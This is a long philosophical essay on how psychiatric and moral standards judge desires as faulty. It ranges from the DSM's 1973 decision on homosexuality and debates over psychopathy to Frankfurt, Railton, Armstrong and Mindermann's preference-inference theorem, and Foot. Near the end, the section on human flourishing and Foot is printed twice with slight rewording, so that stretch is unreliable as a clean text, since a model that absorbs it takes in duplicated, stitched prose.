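Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, traces the idea that homosexuality is a biological fault to the German psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing. In 1886, influenced by Darwinian theory, Krafft-Ebing classed sexual behaviour that could not lead to children, including masturbation, as pathological. By the mid-twentieth century, many American psychoanalysts followed Sandor Rado, who held that heterosexuality was the only biological norm. Rado thought homosexuality was a phobic avoidance of the other sex caused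 by inadequate parenting.

Psychoanalysts drew their conclusions from people who had come to them for treatment. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker instead compared the psychological test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients. The gay men showed no more signs of disturbance than the heterosexual men. Her groups were too small to show that gay and heterosexual men are equally healthy on average, but her results refuted the common belief that all gay men were severely disturbed.

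Most psychiatrists ignored this research until gay activists disrupted the association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. The activists blamed the diagnosis for much of the stigma they faced. The association then invited activists to speak. At the 1972 meeting the psychiatrist John Fryer, disguised as Dr H. Anonymous, described the discrimination gay psychiatrists faced in their profession.

Robert Spitzer, who was on the American Psychiatric Association's task force on diagnosis, wrote the case for removing homosexuality from its diagnostic manual. In the association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973), he proposed that a mental condition is a disorder only if it regularly causes distress or regularly goes with "some generalized impairment in social effectiveness or functioning". Many gay people were satisfied with their orientation and functioned well, so homosexuality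 in itself did not qualify.

Spitzer thought psychiatrists could keep homosexuality as a diagnosis only by counting a failure to function heterosexually as a disorder because society, and many psychiatrists, thought heterosexuality was best. But if falling short of someone's ideal were enough, he argued, they would also have to list religious fanaticism, racism, celibacy (a failure to function sexually) and vegetarianism (an "unnatural avoidance of carnivorous behavior").

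The decision did not depend on whether homosexuality lowers reproduction. Under Spitzer's criterion, childlessness matters only if it distresses or impairs someone, and a monk who keeps his vows has no children but may be content and good at his work. Psychiatrists could therefore accept Spitzer's proposal without agreeing about what causes homosexuality, how it affects the number of children people have, or whether any evolved mechanism has failed. Spitzer insisted that the association was taking no position on the cause or desirability of homosexuality, and wrote that activists would be wrong to say that psychiatry had recognised it as "normal".

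The association's trustees approved the change in December 1973. Psychoanalysts who opposed it petitioned for a referendum, and 58% of the 10,000 members who voted supported the trustees. Opponents have often complained since then that a vote cannot settle scientific questions. But much of the dispute concerned what a list of disorders should include, and a profession can reasonably choose its own policy on that. The members were not voting on what causes homosexuality, which no vote could establish.

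Spitzer's comparison with celibacy is a good argument whatever his motives were. Anyone who wanted to keep the old diagnosis because gay people have fewer children still had to explain why celibate monks were healthy. Critics might also suspect that Spitzer designed his criterion to get the result he wanted, since he admitted that nearly everything in the manual met it apart from homosexuality and perhaps some mild sexual deviations such as voyeurism.

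Spitzer's proposal was weaker in its treatment of distress. He introduced a new diagnosis, sexual orientation disturbance, for gay people who were troubled by their orientation or wished to change it. Two men could have the same desires, and only the unhappy one would have a disorder. Spitzer knew that some psychiatrists attributed such unhappiness to social pressures that gay people had absorbed. A man who was miserable because his parents had thrown him out could be diagnosed with a disorder of his desires, even though the problem might have lain with his parents. Drescher adds that the diagnosis legitimized therapies that aimed to make gay people heterosexual.

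The third edition of the manual replaced this diagnosis with a similar one, and critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height also had a disorder. The association dropped the replacement in 1987. By then Spitzer had reconsidered the argument and concluded, in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III*, that it was about a value judgement on heterosexuality rather than the facts about homosexuality.

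### Whether social values decide too much

Wakefield defends the reasoning behind the 1973 decision in his own terms. Boorse quotes him as holding that even if homosexuality does involve a dysfunction, "evolving social values" allow us to see it as harmless. This defence awkwardly implies that, if there were a dysfunction, a gay man might have had a disorder in 1950 and recovered by 1990 without changing, because his neighbours had become more tolerant.

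Several philosophers have objected to giving society's values this much influence. According to a review by Fagerberg (2023), Rachel Cooper challenges the idea that harm is whatever a society disvalues. Russell Powell and Eric Scarffe propose that a disease must be a dysfunction that people "properly" disvalue, so that mere prejudice would not count. Another difficulty, discussed in *The harmful-dysfunction account of disorder, individual versus social values* (Dussault, 2021), is that what harms people seems to vary much more between individuals than what counts as a disorder. A damaged finger might end a violinist's career but hardly trouble a singer, though both have the same injury.

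Wakefield relies mainly on the dysfunction condition to guard against prejudice. On his account, runaway slaves and political dissidents are not disordered if nothing in them has malfunctioned, however much their society hates them. He says this gives critics of psychiatry an objective "place to stand". Wakefield and Conrad reply that Powell and Scarffe have misinterpreted the account and that the amendment is unnecessary.

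The dysfunction condition protects the runaway slave, but not someone who has a real but harmless dysfunction and lives among people who despise it. Wakefield's dyslexia example does not show that this kind of dependence on society is acceptable, because society affects harm differently there. A girl with dyslexia in a modern city struggles with bus timetables and medicine labels even if everyone she meets is kind about it, whereas a gay man whose only trouble is other people's contempt would be fine if the contempt stopped. A defender of Wakefield could count only the girl's kind of harm, which would answer much of the objection, but society's values would then matter much less than Wakefield has said they do.

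Boorse thinks Wakefield should delete every reference to social values. In *Wakefield on harm, health, and homosexuality* (2024), he argues that Wakefield's remarks about them are either trivial or based on false views about disease or morality, or on unacceptable medical ethics. He also argues that Wakefield's latest test for harm would count homosexuality as harmful to every gay person, so it could not justify the 1973 decision. If Boorse is right about the test, that is a problem for Wakefield's defence of Spitzer but not for Spitzer himself, who relied on the observation that many gay people were content and functioned well.

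In *Harmless Dysfunctions and the Problem of Normal Variation*, Andreas De Block and Jonathan Sholl argue that Wakefield implicitly uses harm to distinguish dysfunctions from normal variation. For instance, if two people differ in how strongly they desire sex, we may call the weaker desire a malfunction because we think that person is missing something. If they are right, the dysfunction condition is not an independent check on our values, because we use those values to apply it. The risk is greater with desires than with hearts, because biologists understand how hearts work much better.

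Other critics point out that some of the conditions psychiatrists treat may be evolved reactions to danger or loss. If a crippling fear were one of these reactions, it would not be a disorder on Wakefield's account, however much distress it caused. Wakefield can accept this and still hold that doctors may treat the fear, just as midwives offer pain relief to women in labour even though nothing has malfunctioned.

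### Psychopathy as malfunction or strategy

Psychopaths are callous, manipulative and impulsive, and feel little remorse. The manual has no separate diagnosis of psychopathy, but it includes antisocial personality disorder, which overlaps with psychopathy and depends more on behaviour such as lawbreaking and deceit. Most psychiatrists and researchers have regarded psychopathy as a disorder. Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, thought the psychopath had a "genuine and very serious disability".

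Some evolutionary psychologists think psychopathy is an adaptation rather than a malfunction. Someone who cheats trusting people and moves on may do well while cheats are rare, so selection could maintain a small number of psychopaths, as it can maintain a minority of hawks among doves in the hawk-dove game. If this is right, psychopathy is not a disorder on Wakefield's account, despite the harm psychopaths do, because no evolved mechanism has failed.

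Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021), in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, tested the two views by looking at handedness. About 10.6% of people are left-handed. Problems in early brain development seem to make people less likely to be right-handed, and people with schizophrenia have about 1.55 times the usual odds of being left-handed or mixed-handed. If 10% of healthy people were left-handed or mixed-handed, about 15% of people with schizophrenia would be. So if psychopathy also results from disrupted development, psychopaths should be right-handed less often than other people.

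The researchers combined 16 comparisons covering 1,818 people. They measured each difference as *d*, which is positive if the more psychopathic group has more people who are not right-handed. The figure for schizophrenia is 0.24.

| Groups compared | Comparisons | People | *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public, high and low in psychopathy | 7 | 757 | 0.01 | −0.24 to 0.26 |
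| Psychopathic and other offenders | 6 | 966 | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.23 |
| Psychopathic and other mental health patients | 3 | 95 | −0.10 | −0.80 to 0.61 |

The figure for the public comes from an analysis that reduced the influence of one study with 342 participants. Without that adjustment, *d* was 0.14, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.32.

None of these differences is statistically significant, and Pullman and colleagues fairly conclude that the disorder view received no support. But their results are only weak evidence against it. The interval for the public includes 0.24, so psychopathic people might differ from others as much as people with schizophrenia do. The comparison of patients is too small to be very informative. Among offenders, the researchers expected *fewer* left-handers in the psychopathic group if the adaptation view was right, because many other offenders have had developmental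 problems. They expected no difference if the disorder view was right, and they found none.

Offenders who scored higher for the callous and manipulative traits of psychopathy were more often right-handed (*d* = −0.27), while those who scored higher for its antisocial behaviour were less often right-handed (*d* = 0.16). This might mean that callousness is an adaptation and that much persistent crime has another cause. But both confidence intervals just include zero, and the result for callousness depends on leaving out one unusual study. Including that study changes *d* to 0.10, in the opposite direction.

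More recently, Packheiser, Borawski and colleagues (2025) reanalysed earlier meta-analyses and added new studies in *Handedness in Mental and Neurodevelopmental Disorders*. They used 402 datasets covering more than 202,000 people, according to PsyPost's *Non-right-handedness is more common across multiple mental health conditions*. Their work supports the assumption that handedness can be a sign of some disorders. But a person could also have a disorder that doesn't affect handedness. If a car crash leaves a right-handed woman of forty with terrifying flashbacks, she will still write with her right hand. Normal handedness among psychopaths would therefore be evidence against the kind of early developmental fault that affects handedness, but it wouldn't rule out other malfunctions.

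Researchers have also looked for other signs of whether psychopathy is a disorder. In an earlier study that Pullman and colleagues describe, offenders with higher psychopathy scores had fewer problems around the time of birth and more symmetrical bodies, which suggests healthy development. People with serious mental disorders tend to have fewer children than average, whereas people with higher psychopathy scores tend to have more. In *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder*, Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2013) defend their finding that more psychopathic offenders were less likely to have been violent towards genetic relatives. We would expect this of an adaptation under Hamilton's rule, because harming relatives makes copies of one's own genes less likely to be passed on.

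These findings fit the adaptation view better than the handedness results do, but each has other possible explanations. An offender who commits many robberies will mostly rob strangers, whether or not he is sparing his family. Having more children today does not show that psychopaths had more in the past, when neighbours in a small band would have known who could not be trusted. The differences that brain scans show between psychopaths and other people do not settle the question either, because people who behave differently must have different brains, and a difference need not be a defect. Pullman and colleagues also accept that extreme psychopathy is almost certainly dysfunctional, just as a bone can be too dense, so the answer may differ from one psychopath to another.

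### Treating and restraining psychopaths

If researchers proved that psychopathy is an adaptation, a psychopath who befriends pensioners and empties their bank accounts would have no disorder by Wakefield's definition. The pensioners would still have lost their money and would have just as much reason to want him stopped.

A parole board deciding whether to release a violent man also doesn't need to know whether he has a disorder. According to *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, psychopathic traits or their precursors can be reliably identified in childhood, are fairly stable through life, and help predict outcomes that matter to the criminal justice system. If the traits help the board estimate risk, they do so whether they come from a malfunction or an adaptation.

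Knowing the origin of psychopathy might help people choose a treatment. On the adaptation view, psychopaths use coercion when it seems likely to benefit them, which suggests making it less rewarding. On the malfunction view, doctors might look for a mechanism to repair. But a person with a malfunction can respond to incentives, and a drug might alter a healthy mechanism, so researchers would still have to test which treatments work.

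Whether a desire counts as a disorder also matters less for blame than it may seem. A judge may want to know whether a man could understand what he was doing and stop himself. A man who lacks sympathy lacks it just as completely whether a mechanism for it failed or natural selection favoured its absence.

Even if psychopathy involves a malfunction, Wakefield's account counts it as a disorder only if it harms the psychopath himself. Harm to his victims is not enough. A psychopath who spends most of his adult life in prison is clearly harmed, but it is harder to say this of a rich, contented swindler who has never been caught. Wakefield could reply that, by our society's values, a life without love or trust is a harm even to someone who does not miss them. The swindler could agree that our society holds these values and still ask why he should share them.

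Suppose there were a safe drug that gave psychopaths ordinary sympathy. Whichever theory of psychopathy is right, the swindler's victims would want him to take it and he might refuse. A diagnosis would not explain why he should agree.

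## Judging values by the person's own standards

The swindler would refuse the drug because being as he is doesn't conflict with anything he cares about. Many people are less comfortable with their desires. A man who has smoked for decades buys nicotine patches every January and is ashamed each spring when he is smoking again. He would agree that his craving is a fault, even if he had no opinion about natural selection.

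The smoker's complaint matters because premise 3 mentions only the standard of what genes would favour, and he is judging by his own. On the simplest account, his standard consists of his wishes about his own desires.

### Wanting to be rid of a desire

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed this account in 1971, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Teaching notes from Pomona College describe Frankfurt's example of a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them, but does not want to take the drug. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

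Frankfurt compares three addicts. The unwilling addict has two conflicting first-order desires, one to take the drug and one not to (MIT OpenCourseWare handout, 2019). She wants the second desire to win, but the first does. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict but has no preference about which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted. All three might have the same changes in the same brain circuits, so a biologist looking for malfunction could not tell them apart. But only the unwilling addict falls short of her own standard.

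Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire, so it is not obvious why it should outrank the desire it is about. The smoker has a craving and a wish to be without it, but the fact that the wish is about the craving doesn't show that the wish is more his own. Appealing to a third-order desire would raise the same question. Frankfurt answered that people can commit themselves decisively to one of their desires and then have no need to appeal to higher-order ones. People probably do stop this way, but they can commit themselves to the wrong desire.

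Suppose Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty about helping Jim, wishes he were the kind of boy who could turn Jim in. On a simple reading of Frankfurt, Huck's sympathy is the desire at fault. Similarly, a gay man whose parents taught him to be ashamed may want to lose his attraction to men as earnestly as the smoker wants to lose his craving. We therefore need a way to examine the wish as well as the desire.

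### What a better-informed self would want

One way to judge a wish by the person's own standards is to ask whether they would still have it if they knew more and thought more clearly. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton described a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make his stomach worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Railton holds that what is good for a person is what this improved version of them would want them to want.

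In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), David Lewis argues that something is a value if and only if we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. He proposes that valuing something is desiring to desire it, and that conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as possible. An addict may therefore desire his euphoria without valuing it. Lewis leaves open whether all human beings would end up valuing the same things.

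Michael Smith begins with a puzzle. These three claims all seem true:

- To judge that an act is right is to hold a belief.
- Anyone who makes that judgement has some motivation to do the act.
- Motivation requires desire.

Yet we can usually hold a belief without having any particular desire. You can believe there is milk in the fridge whether or not you want any, so it is hard to see how a belief about what is right could motivate us by itself. Smith answers that the belief is about our own desires. When we judge an act right, we believe we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. Someone who believes this and has no desire to do it is irrational by their own standards.

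Smith later used an example from Gary Watson to show why we should ask what the improved self would want *for* the actual person. A man who has just lost a humiliating game of squash wants to hit his opponent with the racket. If he were calm and rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But he isn't calm, and if he gets that close he will hit his opponent. So his rational self would want him to smile and leave the court.

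These theories explain the difference between the two stroke patients. The accountant could learn everything about the damage to her brain and still be glad to paint, whereas the gambler would presumably want to stop if he faced what he was doing to his family. The theories also improve on Frankfurt's account of the ashamed gay man. He may want to change only because he believes no gay man can be happy, and if so, he would probably lose that wish once he learned the belief was false.

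### Which better-informed self?

The values a person would hold if she were better informed might depend on how she became informed. Suppose a student of twenty would become a nun if she spent the next year in a convent, and a trader if she spent it at a bank. Either way, she would later learn all about the other life and decide that it was not for her. Both future selves are well informed, and neither has made an obvious mistake. A defender of Railton could reply that complete information would cancel the effect of the order in which she acquired it, but nobody has confirmed that human psychology works this way.

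Vivid knowledge can also change people in ways we would hesitate to call improvement. Lewis's ideal conditions require us to imagine a thing as fully as possible, and anyone who imagined heroin fully enough might come to want it above everything else. Lewis can't exclude this case on the ground that heroin isn't worth wanting, because his theory defines what is worth wanting as what people would value under ideal conditions. He could exclude experiences that damage a person's ability to reason, but that would still leave experiences such as having a child, which can transform what people care about without damaging their reasoning.

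The student might choose for herself which kind of reflection to trust. She may trust her conclusions after a year alone more than her conclusions after a year among persuasive people. But then her present opinion about how to think would decide everything else, and nothing could correct it. If we ask which method she would choose after ideal reflection, we already need to know which reflection is ideal.

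This problem is less serious when nearly all the candidates agree. Some better-informed versions of the smoker might live in the country and others in town, but almost any of them would want him to be free of a craving that he hates and that is ruining his lungs. The student's candidates may not agree like this, and she might have to choose a life when there is no fact about which one her better self would want.

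Even if all the better-informed versions of a person agreed, we would still need to explain why the actual person should follow their advice. This is easy in Lonnie's case, because he wants to feel better and milk will make him feel worse, so the advice serves an aim he already has. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of such theories have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation can be. Correcting a mistake about means seems quite different from replacing what someone cares about for its own sake. If complete knowledge would make a man indifferent to his brother's company, that wouldn't show he is wrong to enjoy it now, and he might take the prospect as a reason to remain ignorant.

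Inconsistency looks like a fault that anyone should want to correct. Carlsmith gives the example of three claims that many people find plausible:

- It is wrong to let a child drown in front of you in order to save your expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy an expensive suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally significant difference between the two cases.

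The claims can't all be true. A moral realist will conclude that at least one is false, but someone who thinks there are no moral truths could leave the contradiction unresolved and keep doing whatever seems right in each case. Carlsmith notes the objection that slaveholders could have defended themselves in the same way.

He also quotes Soares, who finds inconsistencies in himself and cares about resolving them. For Soares, an inconsistency is a fault by his own standard. But if caring about consistency is just one of his preferences, he has to weigh it against the others, and an inconsistency isn't a fault by the standards of someone who lacks that preference. Consistency also doesn't determine which claim to give up. Someone could restore it by giving the suit money to charity, or by deciding that it is fine to let the nearby child drown.

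A reflective standard compares a person's present wants with what they would want if they knew more and thought clearly. It has most authority when it serves something the person already cares about. A swindler meets this standard if he knows what he does to his victims, reasons well and remains content. Whether he is at fault anyway depends on whether some other standard, such as moral truth, binds him.

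### Values as what appeals when imagined

Wentworth identifies a person's values by the longing they feel when they imagine things, a test that does not require a better-informed version of the person. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, he calls this feeling "yumminess", and his examples of what produces it include a great night of dancing, sitting alone on his balcony watching the city, and a mathematical theory of how minds work inside. He contrasts values with "Goodness", his term for the messages that parents, teachers, religions and films spread about what people should value.

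Wentworth thinks that people mostly can't choose what appeals to them, so telling them to value something else often does little except make them miserable. A gay man in a disapproving society, for example, is still attracted to men but is now also ashamed. But Wentworth doesn't advise people to act on every impulse. He describes Albert, who ignores all conventional morality, does what feels good at the time, and ends up broke or without friends he can trust. Wentworth thinks Albert still has the same values but is bad at satisfying them.

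This view supports the gay man against the shame he learnt from his parents, which Frankfurt's account had trouble doing. But it equally supports a heroin addict's craving. The commenter who raised the addict's case pointed out that if everyone around the addict disapproves of heroin, Wentworth's framework describes him exactly as it describes the gay man, as having a value that conflicts with Goodness. The commenter thought the two men differ in what they want to want, since the addict really does want to be without his craving, whereas the gay man is mistaken in thinking he wants to be without his attraction.

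We could test for this difference by imagining that both men move to a city where nobody minds what they do. The gay man's wish to be straight might fade within a year. The addict might still hate spending every day looking for heroin and never seeing his daughter. This test won't always separate the two cases, since some shame outlasts its causes and some addicts would be content. But it does show how a person could be wrong about what they want to want.

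Wentworth's remarks about heroin fit the willing addict better than the unwilling one. He told another commenter that drugs already let people overwrite their values. People usually have good reason to avoid this beforehand, he said, but once it has happened they have no particular reason, from their own point of view, to undo it. The unwilling addict does have a reason, because he wants his old life back. Wentworth could reply that if the thought of seeing his daughter still appeals to the addict, she is among his values too, and heroin is keeping him from her. That is a good reply for many addicts, but if the craving is so strong that no other longing remains, then by Wentworth's definition the addict has no value that counts against heroin, even if he still wishes he were free of it.

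Other commenters described cases where the feeling seems to be a poor guide. A new relationship can be more exciting to think about than a marriage of ten years, though the marriage matters far more to the person. A child in a dangerous home may learn that some habit keeps her safe, and the habit may still attract her as an adult, when she knows the danger has passed. Byrnes mentioned a twelve-year-old girl who longs to wear a crop top with giant sweatpants because older girls and celebrities do. Wentworth replied that the style is one of her values if it appeals to her in itself, but not if what she really longs for is to be liked.

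His reply suggests that we should treat the feeling as evidence of what someone values. He also says people can think they value something a lot and later realise they valued it only a little. If so, an honest report of longing doesn't settle what they value, and we have to interpret it.

### Whether observation can separate errors from values

An observer can't work out what people want by ignoring their feelings and watching only what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The result has practical importance for researchers in artificial intelligence, who would like machines to infer what people want from their behaviour.

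They divide a person into two parts. One is a reward function, R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation to represent how much the person wants it. The other is a planner, p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, weakness of will and bad reasoning. If the behaviour is π, then

p(R) = π

The observer sees π and has to work out p and R. But for any behaviour and any goal, some planner produces that behaviour from that goal. This is easy to prove, because a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the goal it is given satisfies the equation for any R.

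Suppose a man smokes a cigarette after dinner every night. Each row of this table explains his behaviour perfectly.

| Value of smoking | Value of not smoking | How he pursues his goal | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Does what he wants more | Smokes |
| 0 | 1 | Gives in to habit if there are cigarettes in the house | Smokes |
| 0 | 0 | Smokes after dinner, whatever he wants | Smokes |
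| −1 | 0 | Does what he wants less | Smokes |

A man who smokes might be content to smoke, want to stop but be unable to, smoke out of habit with no preference either way, or hate smoking and reliably do what he hates. The last explanation reverses both the goal in the first and the planner that turns goals into actions, so the two explanations predict the same behavior.

Watching the smoker for longer would not settle what he values. He buys patches and tells his wife that he wants to give up, but he may want both to please her and to smoke, and be pursuing both aims efficiently. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the problem remains even if the observer knows what he would do in every possible situation, including everything he would say. His words help only if the observer assumes that he is honest and knows what he wants.

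Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as scientists usually do, doesn't solve the problem. It doesn't even rule out the fourth row of the table, which looks absurd. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The third row needs only that program and a few extra lines to specify that he wants nothing and that his wants make no difference, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing a goal and its planner also adds very little length, so we can't use simplicity to tell a man who wants to be healthy from one who wants to be ill.

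Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify all of a person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would need thousands of details like this. They acknowledge that someone could invent a programming language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest, so their result applies only to languages that don't build in the answer.

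### Biases and preferences

Even people who know someone well can find it hard to say whether a habit is an error or a preference. In a story that psychology teachers tell, a class looked attentive whenever the lecturer moved to the left of the room and bored whenever he moved to the right. By the end of term he was lecturing from the left-hand corner and had no idea why. We could say that he had an irrational bias towards the corner, or that he liked attentive students and had unconsciously learned how to get them.

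Perhaps no fact settles the matter in some cases. If a cook touches a hot pan, a reflex in the spinal cord pulls her hand away before she has time to want anything. The same behaviour would fit a goal of avoiding burns, a dislike of hot pans or a reflex alone. Much of the brain may likewise lack separate parts for what a person wants and how they get it.

People don't consistently treat a response as an error when it no longer serves the purpose it evolved for. Many people think that a couple using contraception are satisfying a real desire but that a man terrified of a harmless snake is making a mistake, though neither the desire nor the fear is serving its evolved purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the related idea of reinterpreting apparent biases as sensible behaviour for our ancestors' surroundings. They object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's,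 "which is certainly not the case". An observer who used evolution to decide what counts as an error would be assuming the standard in premise 3, and could not then cite the results as evidence for it.

Looking inside a person may help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a hand that only four tens can beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls rather than folding, so the better hand will win the money. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and judges from his manner that he has the four tens. If we could read the procedure in her head, we would see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it led her to call when she was likely to win or when she was likely to lose. But we would need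 to know which parts of her brain represented cards, Bob and winning, and those parts aren't labelled.

People work out what their friends want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable, and that these assumptions were not learned from observation alone. But people's judgements are far from uniform. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing the arguments.

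Later researchers have looked for assumptions weak enough to be safe but strong enough to be useful. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tested programs that learn a person's biases, either by assuming at the start that people are nearly rational or by first studying tasks whose goal is already known. In the same year Armstrong proposed starting with the comparisons people make in their own thoughts, as when someone imagines two outcomes and feels that one is worse. Both approaches need assumptions as well as observation. The smoker's friends make a similar assumption when they take what he says on a calm morning more seriously than what he does after dinner.

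### Whether values are whatever they are

The theorem doesn't rule out that a person has definite values. A room with an area of 12 square metres has definite sides, even though the area alone doesn't tell you whether they measure 3 metres by 4 or 2 by 6. In the same way, it may be a fact that the smoker wants to stop, even if his behaviour fits other explanations. The comparison would fail only where the brain has no separate goal to discover.

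However, the theorem does count against concluding that the man must value smoking because he smokes. Economists often infer preferences from choices in this way. The method assumes that people choose competently, and it works well enough when they do. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, someone who misses a goal within their reach may not have wanted to miss it.

Anyone who calls a person's values broken has to make assumptions of this kind too. Suppose a father never visits his son in hospital. He may not love his son, or he may love him but be unable to face the ward. If he loves him, the fault is in how he acts on his values, and he would probably welcome help. A critic who says the father's values are faulty has assumed that he doesn't love his son.

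Step 5 of the argument says that a person's values are not broken in any sense that gives the person a reason to change. Whether this is true of the unwilling smoker depends on what we count as a value. If his values include whatever appeals to him, the craving is one of them, and step 5 is false, because his own wish to be rid of it gives him a reason to change. If his values are only what he would endorse on full reflection, the craving isn't one of them. But then step 5 is true almost by definition when values are judged by reflective standards, because anything he would endorse on full reflection meets those standards. If his values are what he endorses now, they can still fail the standard of what he would endorse if he knew more, as Huck's would if he endorsed returning Jim to slavery.

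## Human flourishing and moral truth as standards

A swindler who knows exactly what he does to his victims and remains content after thinking it over meets his own standards. He might still fall short as a human being, or his values might be morally mistaken. Neither judgment would depend on what he wants or on how many copies of his genes he leaves.

### From good wolves to good people

Geach thought it much harder to get from "man" to "good man" than from "knife" to "good knife". Philippa Foot worked on this problem for most of her career and changed her mind twice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains, in 1959 she compared injustice to an injured limb. Everyone has reason to want working limbs, whatever their plans, and she thought everyone needs the virtues too, because we carry out our plans among people who can help or hinder us. But acting justly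 can require a great sacrifice from someone in a desperate situation, and by 1972 she held that morality, like etiquette, gives reasons only to people with suitable aims. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she tried again, starting with plants and animals.

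## Human flourishing and moral truth as standards

A swindler who knows exactly what he does to his victims and remains content after thinking it over meets his own standards. He might still fall short as a human being, or his values might be morally mistaken. Neither judgment would depend on how many copies of his genes he leaves or on what he wants.

### From good wolves to good people

Geach thought it much harder to derive what makes a man good from what a man is than to do the same for a knife. Philippa Foot worked on this problem for much of her career and changed her mind twice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains, in 1959 she compared injustice to an injured limb. Everyone has reason to want working limbs, whatever their plans, and she thought everyone needs the virtues too, because we carry out our plans among people who can help or hinder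 us. But someone in serious difficulty can lose a great deal by acting justly, and by 1972 she held that morality, like etiquette, gives reasons only to people with suitable aims. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she tried again, starting with plants and animals.

She took her starting point from the philosopher Michael Thompson, who studied sentences like "wolves hunt in packs". This doesn't mean that all wolves do, since a wolf in a zoo doesn't. It doesn't even mean that most do. A naturalist can say that the umbrella jellyfish grows from an egg into an adult, although most of the eggs die. Sentences of this kind describe a life form, the way that creatures of some kind live, and Thompson thinks they allow us to identify defects:

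1. Wolves hunt in packs.
2. This wolf does not hunt with its pack.
3. So this wolf is defective in that respect.

Foot added that the feature must play a part in the creature's life. A peacock's tail attracts mates, so a peacock without one is defective. Her other example is the blue patch on a blue tit's head, which plays no such part, so a bird without it may be merely unusual. Levy (2009) points out that these judgements concern a feature's general role rather than its effect on a given day. A slow deer is defective even if the swift one runs into a trap. The creature also need not suffer from its defect. A wolf that eats what the others kill may do very well, and so may a honeybee that finds nectar and never dances to tell the hive.

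Foot thought we could judge people in the same way. Children take many years to grow up, and adults fall ill and grow old, so people depend on kindness and trustworthy promises. A man without kindness lacks something that human life requires, much as the idle wolf lacks something that wolves need. In Rick Lewis's interview *Philippa Foot*, she accepted Thompson's description of her view, that vice is a form of natural defect. One example is the swindler, who lives off other people's honesty.

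### Why Foot's standard is not about genes

Foot uses the word "function" differently from the biologists who define it by selection. For her, the function of pack hunting is what it does in the lives wolves lead now, whereas calling it an adaptation is a claim about their history. Even if biologists discovered that pack hunting had spread by accident, a wolf that did not join in would still be defective on her account.

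Human good also includes more than survival and reproduction. Foot counts an inability to have children as a defect in a human being, but she denies that choosing childlessness is one, since a person may have good reasons for that choice. The couple who use contraception after their second child are therefore not at fault. Under the universal charge, the man who donates sperm at every clinic and cares only about the number of his descendants has values that come closer to working than almost anyone's. But he probably is at fault, because he feels nothing for any of the children.

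### Whether biology supports the list of virtues

Human beings practice kindness and honesty, but they also form gangs, fight wars and distrust strangers. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, and this plays a part in how lions live, so a male that spared them would seem defective. If hostility to outsiders plays a similar part in human life, a woman who feels none of it would be defective too.

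Foot can reply that such hostility does not contribute to human good, but it may have greatly benefited the winning side. To leave it off the list, we have to decide that their gains do not justify what they did to the losers, which is already a moral judgement. The selected-effects theory of function would make the list independent of our moral opinions but, as critics of Foot point out, it would also include some ugly traits if selection favoured them.

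According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command*, the philosopher John Hare doubts that we can say whether the idle wolf is defective. Whether a trait is adaptive depends on circumstances, so he thinks there is no definite answer to how common it ought to be in a species. In the hawk-dove game, selection keeps one hawk for every three doves. If selection also keeps a few idlers in most wolf packs, a naturalist might write "most wolves hunt and a few live off the rest", and the idle wolf would fit that description.

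Thompson answers that we know our own life form partly by living it, and not only by watching people, the way we learn about wolves. This is reasonable for many human activities, since a person who has made promises understands promising better than an outside observer could. But the swindler is also living a human life, and he would describe it differently.

### The wolf that can reason

Even if the list of virtues is right, it may not give a particular person a reason to act on it. In *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), the philosopher John McDowell imagines a wolf that has gained the power to reason. The wolf can agree that wolves need to hunt in packs and still ask why it should join in, when it could lie in the sun and share the meat afterwards. The general fact about wolves does not give this wolf a reason to hunt. It might find one, for instance that the others will drive it away if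 it doesn't, but that reason would be about its own prospects.

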